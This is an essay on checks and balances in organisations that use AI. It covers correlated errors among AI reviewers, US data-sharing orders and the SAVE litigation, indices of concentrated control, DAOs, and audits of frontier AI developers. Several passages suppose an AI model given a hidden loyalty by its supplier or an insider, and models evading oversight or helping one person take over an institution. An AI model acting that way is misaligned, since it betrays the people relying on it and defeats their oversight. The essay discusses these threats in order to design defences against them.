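Requiring both reviewers to approve an application reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals, while requiring only one approval does the reverse. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, requiring both approvals is better here when fewer than about 57 per cent of applications deserve a grant. That threshold is higher if a wrongful approval does much more harm than a wrongful refusal, as approving an illegal order to the police might. Letting either of two bodies veto an order is equivalent to requiring both to approve it, because the order passes only if neither objects.

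Deciding by a majority of three people reduces both kinds of mistake but takes more work. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues more generally that enough fallible people in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, provided each does better than chance, and that only the amount of work required prevents this.

These figures depend on reviewers behaving the same way in every arrangement, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that they may not. A reviewer whose approval is final has reason to be stricter than one who knows a colleague will check the file again. Adding a second reviewer may therefore make the first less careful, and the agency could gain less than the table shows.

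### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Suppose that three reviewers each stop a bad order 80 per cent of the time, and that any one of them can stop it. If they judge independently, a bad order gets through only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it gets through 20 per cent of the time, and two of the reviewers add nothing. If they make the same judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, it gets through 10.4 per cent of the time.

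Half the independence therefore gives much less than half the protection, measured by how many times safer the arrangement is than a single reviewer. Three fully independent reviewers are 25 times as safe as one, but three half-independent reviewers are less than twice as safe. Adding more half-independent reviewers hardly helps, because even a hundred would let through 10 per cent.

Separate bodies can lose their independence by using the same AI model. A ministry, a regulator and an auditor might each have the power to stop an order, but if all three ask one model whether the order is legal, a wrong answer may mislead them all at once. A supplier could cause this deliberately by giving the model a hidden loyalty.

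The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, across sectors such as healthcare and finance. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a firm cannot see how much the rest of its sector depends on the same few suppliers, and its own controls cannot remove that dependence. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this reliance on a few suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system.

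Using models from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. In a study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas 33 per cent would be expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

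*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of 15 models' legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

We can also express shared errors as a loss of votes. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

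k/(1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on many items, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the result was much the same when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

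*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models was worth only 1.4 independent judges, although its members were right 92 per cent of the time on average. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. If the errors of the three reviewers above were correlated this strongly, they would let through about 8.9 per cent of bad orders instead of 0.8 per cent. This is only a rough indication, because judging an order is a different task from judging an answer.

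Researchers disagree about how much models share. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the excess agreement disappears after allowing for some questions being harder than others, but also that if the models in a study are too alike, their shared mistakes can make questions look harder than they are. For somebody relying on three reviewers, the same number of bad orders gets through under either explanation, but the remedy differs, because changing suppliers won't help with an order that every model finds hard.

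Some pairs of models are also much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, but an average correlation of 0.90 among those of several other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how many patterns the texts of 38 models had in common. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. An institution that wants independent checks would therefore do better to test which models fail together than to count suppliers.

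Even imperfect independence can be worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed 131 times. That two-thirds reduction is considerable, although a vote among three truly independent versions would have failed less than once on average.

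*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than its opponents think. This may well be true of hiring, where one good model could make fewer mistakes than 20 mediocre ones. The argument is less reassuring when the extra reviewers are there to catch what the first one misses.

### The order to eliminate information silos

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 March, is the largest recent attempt to remove divisions of information inside a government. It told agency heads to give officials chosen by Trump or by the agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software, to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change any guidance that obstructed sharing, and to report on regulations that might need to change. The federal government was also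 to have "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that received federal money, even if a third party held it. These instructions applied only as far as the law allowed.

The order lets people the president chooses read the agencies' records, but it does not open the White House's own records to anyone, because its definition of an agency excludes the Executive Office of the President. The Secretary of Labor also received all the unemployment data available to the department's inspector general, whose job includes auditing the department. This gives the secretary a good idea of which unemployment data the inspector general cannot see.

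A separate dispute concerns information about the presidency itself. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said that Trump no longer had to comply with it. According to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*, a judge then ordered the White House Office and other officials to obey the law. If presidential records disappeared, Congress and historians would know less about the presidency even as it learned more about everyone else.

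The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) defends the order on financial grounds. It puts improper payments at $236 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, 74 per cent of them overpayments, and at $2.7 trillion over 20 years. Some of the payments went to people who had died. Separate records plausibly cause such mistakes, since one office may know of a death while another continues to pay. But the total also includes payments with inaccurate records. The White House does not estimate how much money data sharing would save, so the figures are better evidence of a large problem than of how well the order would solve it.

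The watchdog group POGO argues that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. Its concern about purpose is serious, because someone who gives an agency her medical history to get a claim paid has not agreed to let another agency use it to find her relatives. Reichmann, in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, describes a separate "data lake" at the US immigration service that includes tax, medical and biometric records. Once an agency has copied such records, it is difficult to limit their use to the original purpose.

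Trump's *EO 14243* (2025) has led to litigation, and a legal database lists California's suit against the Department of Health and Human Services as a related case. But one of the clearest tests of merged data concerns a system that the administration rebuilt under a separate March 2025 order on elections.

That system, called SAVE, has let agencies check people's immigration status since 1986. The administration added Social Security records, extended the system to native-born citizens, and let states search for many people at once. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the changes aside. According to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, she found that the changes broke three laws and that some states using the system had mistakenly removed citizens from their voter rolls. The government replied that Congress had wanted agencies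 to break down information silos.

In the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of three judges refused on 4 September to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The majority thought the challenge would probably fail and that the federal government had a duty to answer the states' requests. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that disenfranchising even a few lawful voters did more harm than pausing the system. The Supreme Court has not finally decided whether the system is legal.

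SAVE only partly fits the idea of a centre collecting power. It gives the states information they lacked, and each state still decides whom to remove. But many states now depend on the same records, and searching whole voter rolls can produce many wrong results even when the error rate is low. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong, checking 1,000 doubtful registrations might wrongly flag one citizen, while checking five million voters might wrongly flag 5,000.

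Robles (2026), in *Trump signs veterans benefits order calling for improved data sharing*, reports that in September Trump told the departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense to review their technology contracts so that their systems would work together better. A veteran whose service record arrives late may wait longer for a pension, so sharing these records could benefit veterans as well as the government.

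### What division costs

The SAVE case also shows how slow divided government can be. Most states could not use the expanded system for about three months before an election while three courts considered it. That delay was unnecessary if the system turns out to be legal, but if it turns out to be illegal, the Supreme Court's intervention has exposed voters to further mistakes in the meantime.

Divided authorities can also give incompatible orders. RedState's *Here We Go Again* (2026), which favours the expanded system, notes that after Sooknanan blocked it, a judge in Florida ordered the government to restore it for four states under a settlement. Officials could not easily obey both judges.

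Each additional body that has to agree makes deadlock more likely. If an institution requires more people's cooperation for every decision, it will block some good proposals as well as bad orders.

Checking also duplicates work. Based on the figures in the earlier table, requiring a second reviewer's agreement would raise the agency's weekly assessment time from 500 hours to about 775. Gaps between units are a less visible problem. A householder near a regional boundary might claim for the same roof from both regions without either office noticing. Separate units may also stop adjusting to one another, as Bertalanffy feared.

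Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, thinks that AI makes the drawbacks of dividing decisions and information too great. He argues that an event such as a fraud is a single thing, so separate teams for data, algorithms and computing distort the picture of it, and organisations should dissolve such divisions instead of connecting them. He offers no measurements, and he concedes that filtering all decisions through AI centralises power. Even if one team should build the agency's fraud model, that does not mean the same team should decide whom to accuse or check its own results.

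### Sharing information without sharing command

Many of these gaps can be closed without giving anyone the whole file. To catch the householder with two claims, a regional office only needs to know whether another region has already paid for a roof at that address. A shared register could return a yes or no. If someone outside the office keeps a record of every search, officials who look up their neighbours risk being caught.

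Limiting access to information slows its use. Before its expansion, SAVE generally required officials to submit requests one at a time. This made it impractical for checking a whole voter roll, but it also limited how many people one mistake could affect. A compromise would be to allow large searches but require a person to confirm each match with the voter before removing anyone. That would be slower than automatic removal but much faster than looking up every voter individually.

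An independent auditor, by contrast, needs broad access but no power to run the programme. She should be able to open the original files, because an auditor who reads only head office's AI summaries will miss whatever they omit. She also needs a budget and a job that head office cannot take away. If she uses AI, it should make different mistakes from the AI she is auditing.

Finding a mistake helps little unless somebody can correct it. A body with a veto can stop an order before it takes effect, while one with a power of reversal can undo it afterwards. Suppose 2 per cent of the agency's 3,000 weekly decisions are wrong. A veto panel that takes a week to review each file delays decisions for 3,000 households to prevent 60 mistakes. If the panel reviews decisions after they take effect, nobody waits, but 60 households live with a wrong decision until the panel reverses it.

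It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for orders that are hard to undo. An overpaid grant can be reclaimed, but a citizen missing from the roll on election day cannot vote the following week. In the agency, dismissing all the inspectors or deleting the regions' files might need the regions' consent, while ordinary grants could go ahead subject to appeal.

The power to reverse a decision also depends on having the means to carry out the reversal. If an appeal panel can order a payment but only head office's computer can make it, head office can block the payment by doing nothing. The panel would have more effective control if it could instruct the bank directly.

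## How to measure concentrated control in an organisation that uses AI

Suppose a new minister suspects that head office runs a grants agency whose ten regional managers still sign the grants. To find out, she could measure who communicates with whom, whose votes can change a result, or who makes which decisions. Researchers have an index for each, but all three can be low even when one person controls the organisation. AI makes this more likely, because a system can influence a decision without appearing on the organisation chart or casting a vote.

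### Who communicates with whom

In 1979 the sociologist Linton Freeman proposed an index of how far a network centres on its best-connected member. It is the sum of the differences between that member's number of links and each other member's, divided by the largest sum possible in a network of n members, which is (n − 1)(n − 2).

In a five-member star, Leavitt's wheel, the person in the centre has four links and the others have one each. The centre therefore has three more links than each of the four others, and these differences add up to 4 × 3 = 12. That is the largest possible total, so the index is 1. In a ring, Leavitt's circle, everyone has two links and the index is 0. The index is 0.17 for his chain and 0.58 for his Y. Ranking his four networks by the index gives the same order as ranking them by how many members agreed on a leader.

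Freeman's index measures centralisation rather than integration. It is 0 for five people linked in a ring, and also 0 if all five can write to each other, although the ring has five links and the second group has ten. The index also ignores what people write and whether anyone acts on it, so the agency's mail server would count as central because it has a link to every office, even though it makes no decisions.

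The result also depends on whom the observer counts as a member. If the ten regional offices each talk only to two neighbours, they form a ring with an index of 0. If all ten also consult the same AI system and the observer counts it as an eleventh member, the system has ten links, each office has three, and the index rises to 70/90, or 0.78. A survey that asked staff which colleagues they talk to would omit the AI system, so the index would stay at 0.

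### Whose vote can change the result

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a measure of voting power in 1965. It counts how often a winning group would lose without a particular voter.

If a company's three owners have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51, the largest owner can win with either or both of the others. That gives three winning groups, and he is essential to all of them. Each of the other two owners is essential only to the group that pairs them with the largest owner. That makes five essential votes, so the owners' shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The second owner has 49 times as many votes as the third but the same power, because either can supply the one vote that the largest owner lacks.

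If the largest owner buys the smallest owner's vote, he has 51 votes and his share of power rises from 3/5 to 1, even though the register of owners hardly changes.

Banzhaf's index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. If the two smaller owners are sisters who always vote together, they form a bloc of 50, and the largest owner's share of the power falls to one half. The index also does not measure the influence of whoever writes the motions. If a grants committee has nine members with one vote each, the index gives each member a ninth of the power, even if all nine vote as an AI summary recommends.

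### Who makes which decisions

Surveys of who may make which decisions, like the one Bloom, Garicano and their co-authors used in factories, can cover decisions that are never voted on, and the answers are easy to compare between firms. But a manager may overstate her freedom to decide, so it helps to ask head office the same questions. A survey also covers only the decisions its designers thought of, and until recently few designers would have asked who writes an AI system's instructions.

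One way to turn the answers into an index is to weight each decision by its importance and credit that weight to the part of the organisation that makes it. The index is the sum of each part's squared share of the total weight. It is 1 if one part decides everything and 1/n if n parts have equal shares. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

In the grants agency, let the centre hold 30 per cent of the decision weight and each of the ten offices 7 per cent. The index is

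0.30² + 10 × 0.07² = 0.139

which is about what seven equal deciders would give. The weights are a matter of judgement. If every decision counts equally, a single order to close a regional office disappears among 3,000 grants a week. Anyone who publishes such an index should publish the weights too, and say how much the result changes under others.

### How much a recommendation changes

Suppose head office now introduces an AI system that recommends a decision on every application. The offices keep their formal rights but follow the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. There are three ways to measure control in this arrangement.

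| What counts as central control | Centre's share | Each office's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only decisions the centre has the formal right to make | 30% | 7% | 0.139 |
| Also every case in which an office follows the recommendation | 96.5% | 0.35% | 0.931 |
| Also the 40% of the offices' cases in which the recommendation changes the outcome | 58% | 4.2% | 0.354 |

The first count leaves out the recommendations. The second includes too much, because it attributes to the centre decisions that the managers would have made anyway. By that count, a clerk who correctly guessed every manager's decision and told nobody would control the agency. The third count is the right one, because it adds only the cases in which a different recommendation would have changed the outcome, which is the test of effective control.

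The managers can agree with 95 per cent of recommendations even though only 40 per cent make a difference. Out of 100 applications, a manager might make the recommended decision in 55 and reject it in five, whatever head office said. In the other 40 she would follow either recommendation. She therefore agrees with head office in 95 cases, made up of the 55 she would have decided the same way anyway and the 40 in which head office determines the outcome.

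A trial can distinguish these cases. The agency picks some applications at random and reverses the recommendation, so that "approve" becomes "refuse". If managers reach the originally recommended answer in 95 per cent of the ordinary files and 55 per cent of the reversed ones, the recommendation changes the outcome in 40 per cent of files. This assumes that nobody rejects a recommendation merely because head office made it. With 200 files in each group, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points, which puts the index between 0.30 and 0.41.

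No family should lose its home because of the experiment. The agency could therefore use closed files, mixed in with new ones so that managers don't know which are which, and cancel any decision on the closed files before it takes effect.

An easier and safer trial is to have managers decide before they see the recommendation, but it tends to underestimate control. In the 40 cases where a manager would accept either answer, she might have chosen the recommended one unaided in 20. The trial would show a difference of only 20 per cent and give an index of 0.225, because it misses the cases in which head office could have changed her decision but happened to agree with her.

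Where a trial is impossible, an auditor can compare decisions before and after head office changed the system's instructions. If grants to pensioners fell in all ten regions in the week of the change, and no rule or budget had changed, the new instructions are the likely cause. The auditor can also compare days when the system was out of order with days when it was working. This evidence is weaker than a trial because a storm or a new budget may affect decisions in the same week.

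All these figures also assume that head office controls the AI system. If the supplier's training determines the recommendations, the supplier has 28 per cent of the decision weight, head office has only its original 30 per cent, and the index is 0.186 instead of 0.354. The managers behave identically in both cases, so the index is of little use until someone has found out who can change the system.

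### An assessment in five steps

An assessor with access to the agency's staff and records could proceed as follows.

1. List the consequential decisions.
2. Record who starts, approves, vetoes and reverses each one.
3. Measure the delay and completeness of the reports behind them.
4. Find out who can change the AI system's instructions, access and training.
5. Test whether a refusal would hold.

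A decision belongs on the list if it involves a lot of money, would be hard to undo, or affects who makes later decisions. The assessor should fill in the names from recent cases as well as from the rulebook.

| Decision | Who starts it | Who approves it | Who can veto it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household's grant | Inspector | Regional manager | Nobody | Appeal panel |
| Each region's budget | Head office | Grants committee | Minister | Grants committee |
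| Closing a regional office | Head office | Grants committee | The regions | Nobody, once the staff have left |
| The AI system's instructions | Technician | The same technician | Nobody | The same technician |

The last row should worry the minister most, because no member of the grants committee has any part in it. The technician may not have noticed how much power she holds.

The assessor can measure delay by comparing the date of each decision with the date of the event that made it necessary, such as a storm. To measure completeness, which takes more work, she could ask one inspector to visit 100 houses and set the right grant for each, and an equally experienced inspector to set the grants from the files alone. The square of the correlation between their figures is a rough estimate of completeness, so a correlation of 0.8 means about 64 per cent. The true figure is probably higher,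 because even two inspectors who both visited the houses would sometimes disagree.

These measurements indicate whether the centre knows enough to decide better than the offices, which depends on the delay threshold for each kind of decision. They also help to distinguish two problems. One is that a centre with poor reports makes avoidable mistakes when it decides anyway. The other is that a centre with excellent reports could quickly take over the decisions it now leaves to the offices, so the offices remain free only as long as it chooses not to.

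A log of changes to the AI system is better evidence than a policy about who may make them. The assessor should ask who wrote the current instructions, who can read the managers' files through the system, and whether it can send payments or only recommend them. She should also ask the supplier how often it replaces the model and whether the agency can keep the old version. If the agency can't, the supplier can change the decisions in all ten regions without telling anyone.

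Stead and Hobbs, following Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This ability is hard to observe in an organisation where nobody resists, so the last step is a test. The assessor can start with past refusals. If a manager rejected a recommendation, the assessor can check whether her decision stood or head office passed the file to someone else, and whether she got her next promotion.

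If there are no past refusals, the agency can stage one. A manager refuses to approve a test payment, and the assessor checks whether the computer sends it anyway. The agency can also switch off the AI system for a day to see how much work staff can do without it. At ten minutes each, a day's 600 applications need 100 hours of work. If the remaining staff can spare only 40 hours, they can decide 240 of them. The agency could then hardly refuse if the supplier doubled its price or made a change to the model that the committee disliked. Stead and Hobbs describe this kind of dependence in whole societies, which may be unable to do without AI once the alternatives have disappeared.

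### Organisations without a head office

A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a useful test of these measures because its founders usually meant it to have no central authority. Its members hold tradable tokens, and most DAOs give each token one vote. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can carry out a proposal automatically once it passes. Many DAOs run financial services such as cryptocurrency lending.

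*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and two colleagues, 2025) reviews research on voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). One analysis, which all four worked on, covered 872 DAOs. In a substantial minority of them, 7.54 per cent or about 66, the contributors (people with a role in the project, such as owners, administrators and developers) had enough voting power on average to decide alone. In the rest, contributors needed other people's votes.

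Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) found in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* that "blockvoters" control 76.2 per cent of the voting power in decisions. According to Balietti and colleagues, the analysis covered 342 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), and a blockvoter is a user with more than 5 per cent of the total vote on a proposal.

The 76.2 per cent shows that large voters dominate these decisions, but it is not an index of concentration, because it does not show whether those voters have to persuade one another. In a single vote, 15 blockvoters with about 5.1 per cent each could make up that share, and so could one person. The 15 would contribute only 0.04 to the sum of squared shares, whereas the one person would contribute 0.58 and win every majority vote alone.

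When turnout is low, the share of tokens someone holds is a poor measure of their power. Participation in DAOs averaged about 6.3 per cent in one study that Balietti and colleagues cite, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. In Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs, voters use on average less than 10 per cent of the tokens. If a proposal needs only a simple majority and there is no minimum turnout, people with less than 5 per cent of the tokens can then decide the vote. A holder with 3 per cent would look insignificant in a list of owners, but would win any vote in which the only other voters were two people with 1 per cent each.

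Voting power has to be measured at each vote because holdings change quickly. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy accumulated Compound's tokens and used them to pass a proposal that moved part of Compound's reserves to a vault under his control. An assessor who had measured concentration a few months earlier would have missed him. Holdings can also overstate the control that a holder exercises. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold many tokens for their customers and could vote with them, but had never done so in the research that Balietti and colleagues review.

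The ledger also does not show who controls an address. Five addresses with 10 per cent each add 0.05 to the index if they belong to five people and 0.25 if they belong to one. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* describes a European Central Bank working paper that examined the top 100 token holders and top 20 voters in each of four financial DAOs. The paper found that a handful of actors held much of the voting power, although its data come from 2022 and 2023.

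The five steps would reveal several things that these voting figures omit. Ten people wrote 68 per cent of the formal proposals to change Ethereum, the blockchain that most DAOs use, so the right to start a decision can be more concentrated than the right to vote on it. Many DAOs vote on a separate website to save fees, and someone may then have to carry out the result and could refuse. When a program carries out the result instead, nobody can refuse, even if the decision is bad.

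AI could make the voting figures look better without spreading control. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could vote for absent members according to their stated preferences. They describe one project, Ailve DAO, whose agent analyses proposals, votes on them and pays out the money. If such agents raised turnout from 6 to 90 per cent, every concentration index based on votes might fall. But if most members used the same model with its standard settings, its developer could influence more votes than any blockvoter. Balietti and colleagues warn of a similar return to centralisation if members have no oversight of an AI system that sets voting weights or decides which proposals come first.

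### What existing audits would reveal

The two most relevant audit arrangements in the United States concern the companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They would not apply to the grants agency, but the agency might learn something about its supplier from either of them.

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

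The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will use internal controls to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and ensure the company fixes any problems.

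The committee is the most useful part for detecting concentrated control, because it can hear from the auditor without going through the chief executive. The audit is less promising, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the people who run the company decide what the controls are intended to do. If a chief executive openly had a model trained to favour him, the controls could still be operating as intended. None of the four commitments requires a company to record who can change a model's training, or to publish what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so it may be hard to compare companies' audits.

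Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

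From 2028 these companies must be audited every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit report must assess internal controls in detail, including how the company has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for them. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

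Assessing who has been empowered to do what is close to the second step above. The Act also requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. This could help expose an engineer who gave a model a hidden loyalty, but an executive with the authority to order the same change would be harder to catch, because the change would be authorised.

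The Act's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make certain weapons, committed serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a model faithfully helped one person take over an institution, the definition usually wouldn't cover it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

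From 2027 large developers must also disclose their owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, but a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50 per cent. That threshold is too high to identify who has control. If one shareholder has 49 per cent of the votes and 51 others have 1 per cent each and vote at random, the largest shareholder decides almost every motion, yet the company would not have to name him. A founder whose special shares carry extra votes could own much less than 49 per cent of the company and still have a majority of the votes. A company that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

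The Act offers some help with refusal. Developers may not retaliate when employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. This directly addresses the kind of concealment Pan and Chen found in China. But the Act doesn't protect employees who decline to carry out an order without reporting anything. Fines for failing to have an audit are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies of this size.

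The federal government also has a rulebook for frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what it would reveal about control.

The grants agency would therefore have to obtain most of what it needs through its contract with the supplier. It could ask who can change the model and require notice before any change. It could also insist on keeping the old version long enough to run both versions on the same closed files and see which grant decisions differ. If it was unhappy with the results, having a copy of its data in a format another supplier can read would make it easier to leave.
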